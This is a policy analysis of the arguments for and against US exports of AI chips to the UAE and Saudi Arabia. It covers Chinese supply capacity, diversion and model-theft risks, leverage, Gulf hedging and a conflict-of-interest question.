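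## The dispute over whether the United States should supply the Gulf

Trump administration officials justified the 2025 chip deals partly by claiming that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not, as Just Security reported at the time. This is the backfill argument. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Gulf states will build large AI data centres whatever Washington decides.
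2. If Washington refuses them chips, they will buy Chinese ones.
3. China can deliver those chips.
4. The first supplier keeps the customer, because software, trained staff and later orders follow the first purchase.

If all four are true, refusing a sale costs American companies money and influence and prevents nothing.

Supporters usually make only part of this argument at a time. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser when the deals were made, said they would establish American technology as the global standard "before our competitors can catch up", according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. He later called the decision to sell to the UAE a turning point (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Matt Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute said that China "would have had a much freer hand" if Washington had enforced the Biden administration's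 AI Diffusion Rule (The Hill, *Trump walks ‘geopolitical tightrope’ in AI race*).

Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar case. In November 2025, after failing to get permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, he wrote that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang issues China warning after victory lap in Washington*). Nvidia profits from every sale, so its claims about Chinese competition need checking against other evidence.

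### Whether Gulf states would build anyway

Gulf governments have the money and land to build without American approval, but an AI data centre is useless without accelerators. They can also invest abroad. Semafor reported that G42 already has more computing capacity in the United States than in the UAE. MGX recently increased its commitment to a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). If Washington blocked chip sales to Abu Dhabi, some of the money would probably be spent on American chips for data centres in other countries.

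Gulf officials have also become more cautious. The UAE's minister of state for AI has called the country's programme a measured expansion, in contrast to "blindly" building ahead of demand.

The war makes building at home less attractive too. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security modelled a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computers, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. Aon's April 2026 price for war cover was ten times higher, at 5 percent of the insured value. A state can build at a loss for strategic reasons, but it is unlikely to build 5 gigawatts at a loss without an assured supply of chips.

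### Whether they would turn to China

The two years after October 2023 are the best available test of whether Gulf buyers would turn to China if the United States restricted supply. Washington required licences for the Gulf and approved relatively few advanced chips, mostly for Microsoft. G42 could have bought more from Huawei, but it scrapped its Huawei equipment and waited until November 2025 for its own large approval. Huawei offered a few thousand chips in the region in 2025 and made no known sale.

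This suggests that a delay doesn't push Gulf buyers towards China, but a permanent refusal might. G42 had good reason to expect approval eventually, and would have had less reason to avoid Huawei if Washington had permanently ruled out approval.

Even then, a Chinese supplier could compete for only part of the business. Under the reported Emirati terms, 400,000 of the 500,000 chips a year would go to American companies, which would not replace them with Huawei's. The other 100,000 would go to G42. To match 100,000 GB300s, Huawei would have to supply about 200,000 Ascend 950DTs for equal memory bandwidth, or 500,000 for equal 8-bit arithmetic speed.

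### Whether China could deliver

The answer depends on the size of the order and the year. The table uses Epoch AI's production estimates, including its deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030.

| Order | 2026 | 2030, optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 Ascend chips | Yes. Huawei offered Egypt about this many | Easily |
| The equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Only by giving up 70,000 to 175,000 Ascend 950DTs, between a fifth and just over half of the year's supply | Yes, with less than 1 percent of Huawei's output |
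| The equivalent of 500,000 GB300s | No. It would take 1 to 2.5 million 950DTs, and Huawei will make about 320,000 | Possible, with 7 to 10 percent of Huawei's output |

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China's shortage of computing power limits its ability to export AI chips. ChinaTalk notes that every chip China sends to the Gulf is one fewer for Chinese companies. Huang takes the opposite view in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. His claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's admission that it can't meet demand, or with the applications to ship 3.4 million American accelerators to China.

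So China cannot fill the gap in 2026, but it might by 2030. Sacks's phrase "before our competitors can catch up" implies that they haven't yet, so his argument is also about the future. Supporters have a stronger argument when they say that American companies should establish themselves before China has chips to spare. Chavez also thinks the time to strike good deals may be running out, as Chinese companies improve their chips and expand their cloud businesses abroad.

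China's current chip shortage may leave Gulf buyers with no large alternative to American chips before about 2029. If so, the United States can ask for strict conditions now without losing the sale.

### Whether the first seller keeps the customer

Early sales do create loyalty, because moving programs from CUDA to Huawei's software is slow and expensive. The Emirati telecoms operator e& showed similar loyalty to Huawei.

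But G42 gave up its Huawei equipment when it decided that American chips were worth more. A rich buyer with government backing can afford to switch, and it has a chance to do so every few years, when its accelerators become outdated.

A small sale could matter if customers tend to stay with their first supplier. Just Security suggested in 2025 that Beijing might use modest clusters of Huawei chips, running Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, to draw foreign users into Chinese technology. On this view, a sale of 2,000 chips to a ministry could be worth contesting even though they couldn't replace 500,000. But American companies could contest it with a small, well-supported offer, so the risk of losing such sales is a weak argument for approving a gigawatt campus.

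Chinese models also weaken the influence the United States gains by selling chips. According to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026), a strategy based on chips may struggle to counter cheap, open Chinese models. A Saudi company can run these models on Nvidia hardware, so selling the hardware secures Nvidia's position but not that of American AI developers.

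Some supporters of supplying the Gulf want the United States to gain more than the region's loyalty. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia pay for data centres in poorer countries, with American cloud companies running them. The Chinese government currently spends more on AI infrastructure abroad than the US government. The proposed model is Microsoft and G42's Kenya project, which has since failed.

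### Diversion to China

Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, and said buyers police themselves because they want to keep buying (Fortune). Sacks told an audience in Riyadh that there had been "a great deal of misunderstanding" about diversion (WBOW, a US radio station).

Huang's first claim was too strong. RAND noted the same spring that estimates of chips smuggled into China typically ran to tens of thousands. His point about weight is better, because G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day.

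Counting racks doesn't show who uses them. Just Security warned in July 2026 that when Washington dropped licences for approved Emirati companies, it also dropped the licences' limits on remote Chinese use. BIS's November rule on remote access closed much of that gap, although it depends on operators finding out who really owns their customers.

Five percent of a full year's Emirati quota is 25,000 GB300s, or about 62,500 H100e. If those chips ended up serving Chinese companies, they would add roughly 7 percent to the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Washington has approved the sale of almost 580,000 Nvidia chips directly to China, with about nine times as much computing power as the leaked chips would have, though few have arrived. Those approvals should be a far greater concern to anyone who considers a small leak from Abu Dhabi unacceptable.

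Huang has become less persuasive on this subject. He resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, reports that he returned as chief executive after 11 days and then faced questions from Congress. He told lawmakers that he did not believe she was a spy, and some of them accused him of "willful blindness" to security risks (AP, *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks*, 2026). The scandal is not evidence that anyone diverted chips from the Gulf.

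### Theft of models and pressure from a host government

A thief may find a model's weights more valuable than the chips, and much easier to move. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte:

Copying time = size of the model ÷ speed of the connection

Copying it would take about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 billion bits a second. Limiting outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second would stretch that to nine days, giving guards time to notice. Text answers are small, so a limit need not disrupt the service much, although a busy site would need a higher one. A limit would not stop an employee who could walk out with a storage drive.

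The host government could also order local staff to hand over data or give officials physical access to the machines. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Arab News for *Oil to algorithms* (2025) that the danger of American intellectual property leaking to adversaries is "very real".

Microsoft's agreement with G42 does the most to address these worries. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. Microsoft has also considered a "vault within a vault", which would separate its chips and model weights from the rest of the building. Chavez found in October 2025 that these commitments covered only systems Microsoft operates, and that Stargate UAE had no equivalent. Penalties are also a weak remedy for theft, since a court can't ensure that a thief gives up every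 copy of a model.

Supporters can reply that the UAE would lose far more from a theft than it gained. Its AI plans depend on American companies returning with new chips and models, and one proven case could end that. American developers can also limit the damage by keeping their most advanced unreleased models in the United States, though that would make Abu Dhabi less useful for training.

### Moving computing out of the United States

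Sending chips to the Gulf reduces computing in the United States only when chips are scarcer than data centres with the power to run them. Public opposition is making those data centres scarcer. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. By late August, New York had enacted a moratorium on the largest data centres and Texas had an effective freeze on new ones, according to The National (2026).

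The United States also faces a wait for grid equipment. Imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and AGSI expects new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment to lengthen the wait.

Critics answer that if American companies can build in Abu Dhabi, they will press less for faster permits and more electricity at home. Just Security, which made this argument in 2025, suggested requiring cloud companies to keep a large share of their chips in the United States, or approving further Gulf sales only as construction at home kept pace. The UAE's promise to finance equally large American data centres is meant to address the same concern, but financing doesn't help where a moratorium blocks construction.

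Trump now seems to share some of the critics' worry. In November 2026 he threatened to tax companies that build abroad. *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (MEED, 2026) describes the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. A tax would fall hardest on the American companies that were supposed to use most of the Emirati chips. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) identifies a possible advantage for Gulf technology companies in the uncertainty. Those companies would still need American chips to benefit.

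### Dependence on autocratic governments

Some critics would object even if security were perfect, because they don't want governments without free elections to control a large share of the world's computing power. Anthropic has called for keeping the chips in democratic countries, which would also have hindered the Abu Dhabi project of its competitor OpenAI.

The UAE now looks unlikely to have the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029, though an unnamed US official said in 2025 that it could. The first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will probably not be complete before late 2028, when Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should be more than twice as large.

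The administration's supporters mostly reply that these governments are useful partners. In July 2025, Sacks noted that the United States already had a hostile government on one side of the Persian Gulf and asked, "Do we have to alienate everybody?" (The National, 2025). The UAE's support during the war has strengthened his argument. BIS also credits the UAE with over $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

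Chavez takes a position between the two. He thinks the deals could spread American rules on transparency and security to non-democracies, but only if Washington enforces them. Otherwise, American technology would serve other interests. Microsoft has reportedly barred G42 from using its chips for surveillance, and G42 must ask before sharing the technology with foreign governments or armed forces. It is doubtful that these terms protect anyone inside the UAE, because a surveillance system needs only a few chips, which the state could buy elsewhere.

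### The Emirati stake in a Trump family business

Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company before Washington approved G42's first 35,000 chips, Just Security reports. The families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded the company. Just Security suggests that the connection may also have helped the UAE win its favourable treatment in July 2026, but offers no evidence that one was given in return for the other.

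The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Trump has said that his sons handle the business and that he did not know about the investment. The company, World Liberty Financial, has denied that it had anything to do with chip policy.

The order of events is consistent with a favour but doesn't prove one. Sheikh Tahnoon's investment wouldn't explain why Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. However, the UAE later gained privileges that Saudi Arabia still lacks. BIS attributes those to military cooperation against Iran, which is a plausible reason by itself.

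The investment damages the policy even if nobody traded chips for it. Officials who approve a sale to G42 are helping a business partner of the president's family, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they judged the security risks impartially. A future administration would also find it easier to reverse a decision that many Americans associate with corruption.

### Who has the leverage after delivery

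Washington's leverage over the UAE comes mainly from chips it hasn't yet approved for export. If the UAE receives 500,000 chips a year for five years, it will still need 80 percent of the chips for the full campus after the first year, and Washington can demand a lot in return for them. By the end of the fifth year the UAE will have them all, but the oldest will be several generations behind, and it will want replacements. American influence over the campus would therefore shrink as the chips arrived, but it wouldn't disappear.

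The delivered chips would keep working for years without American help. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, a site that could get no spare parts would still have about 95 percent of its accelerators after five years. Losing access to new generations of chips would hurt much more, because each generation does far more computing for the same power.

Winter-Levy writes that in a dispute, Gulf governments could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Each of these steps would also harm the government that took it.

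| Action | Who can take it | How quickly it would work | Main cost to that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or withdraw approval for new chips | Washington | Within months | Lost sales, and less capacity for American cloud companies |
| Stop spare parts and software updates | Washington, through American suppliers | Over several years | Other foreign buyers trust American suppliers less |
| Halt investment in the United States | Gulf governments | Within months | Lost returns and goodwill |
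| Cut power or block access to a site | Gulf governments | Immediately | Tenants leave |
| Seize the chips | Gulf governments | Immediately | No new American chips, and danger to the defence relationship |
| Buy from Huawei | Gulf governments | A year or more, in small numbers | Possible loss of American approvals |

Seizure is probably the least likely possibility while the UAE depends on the United States for defence against Iran. A Gulf government would more plausibly use its position to ask quietly for better prices or a larger share of the computing for its own organisations. Frozen payments would affect the UAE's promised $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States more than the accelerators that G42 has already paid for.

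As of December 2026, Washington has the stronger bargaining position. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi need about 100,000 GB300s, and G42 must become a US company by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep importing chips without licences. Just Security still argues that the administration gave away too much in July, because the UAE made no visible new concession on its relations with China or Russia. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will come to own most of G42, which would give US authorities more oversight of the company and Sheikh Tahnoon less control.

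Washington's policy could also change. Just Security describes the July rule as vulnerable to new leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that there was growing agreement on limiting chip exports to China (AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). Hancock reports that members of both parties want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. These proposals mainly concern China, but Gulf buyers have already seen American rules change quickly.

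### Why Gulf governments keep ties to both sides

Al Majalla's *Could China gatecrash the US-Gulf AI wedding?* calls the Gulf approach "technological hedging". A government that depends entirely on American technology has little protection if Washington raises its demands or cuts off supplies. Chinese technology gives it an alternative and a stronger position in negotiations over prices and access.

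China is also too important a customer for the Gulf states to offend. Just Security pointed out in 2025 that much of the money they had promised to invest in the United States came from selling oil to China.

Saudi Arabia's use of DeepSeek is a good example of hedging, because it adds a Chinese option without displacing American suppliers. DeepSeek's models run in Dammam data centres that belong to Aramco Digital, part of the Saudi state oil company, which keeps the data inside the kingdom. Al Majalla also raises the possibility that such an arrangement would give DeepSeek rented access to restricted chips. That would happen if DeepSeek's own engineers could use the machines, but not if the data centres only ran a published model locally.

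Gulf states and companies have also spread their risk in other ways. The UAE has developed its own Falcon models, and Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum-computing company. Humain buys from AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon as well as Nvidia. This protects it if one supplier is late, but not if Washington stops issuing licences.

Even a small Chinese supply option can help Gulf governments bargain with Washington. A few thousand Ascend chips could never fill the Abu Dhabi campus, but American officials who feared losing the Gulf might still offer better terms to prevent the sale. Gulf governments therefore benefit when Washington believes the backfill argument, whether or not it is true.

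Gulf states can hedge between the United States and China only to a limited extent. Al Majalla mainly warns that Washington will force them to choose, and G42 has in effect already chosen. Saudi Arabia has kept more options open and still needs a licence for every large shipment of chips, though nobody has shown that one caused the other.

### China's stated position

Beijing said little in public about the 2025 Gulf deals. Just Security found this notable because China had reacted very differently when other countries dropped its technology companies. China had good reason to stay quiet, since it had no comparable supply of chips to offer and a public quarrel could have endangered its oil trade and other business in the region.

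In May 2025 China's commerce ministry called the US warning against Huawei's Ascend chips an abuse of export controls, and said that anyone who helped enforce it could be breaking Chinese law against foreign sanctions. A Gulf company that cited the warning when refusing Huawei's chips could in theory face penalties in China, so giving a commercial reason would be safer.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

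Several of these disputes are about facts, even though the evidence is incomplete.

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Can China supply a large foreign site? | A confirmed foreign order for tens of thousands of Ascends, delivered on time |
| Do chips or computing time in the Gulf reach forbidden users? | Published results of inspections and audits of rental customers |
| Do Gulf sales reduce computing in the United States? | Figures on powered American buildings that are waiting for chips |
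| Do early sales keep customers loyal? | What Gulf buyers choose when they replace their first large clusters |
| Did private investments influence chip approvals? | Internal records of how officials reached their decisions |

Even with better evidence, people would disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose two officials agree that a leading American model has a 2 percent chance each year of being stolen in Abu Dhabi, or about 10 percent over five years. One thinks of the model as a product that will soon be outdated, and considers the risk worth taking for exports and an ally's support. The other thinks it could give China a decisive military advantage, and wouldn't accept even a tenth of that risk.

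Vice President JD Vance made the administration's preference clear when he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (CFR). Critics who expect AI to become much more powerful tend to disagree, arguing that the United States should be slow to share computing power because it would be hard to get back. People who agree on all of this may still differ over whether an autocratic ally should have this computing power at all.
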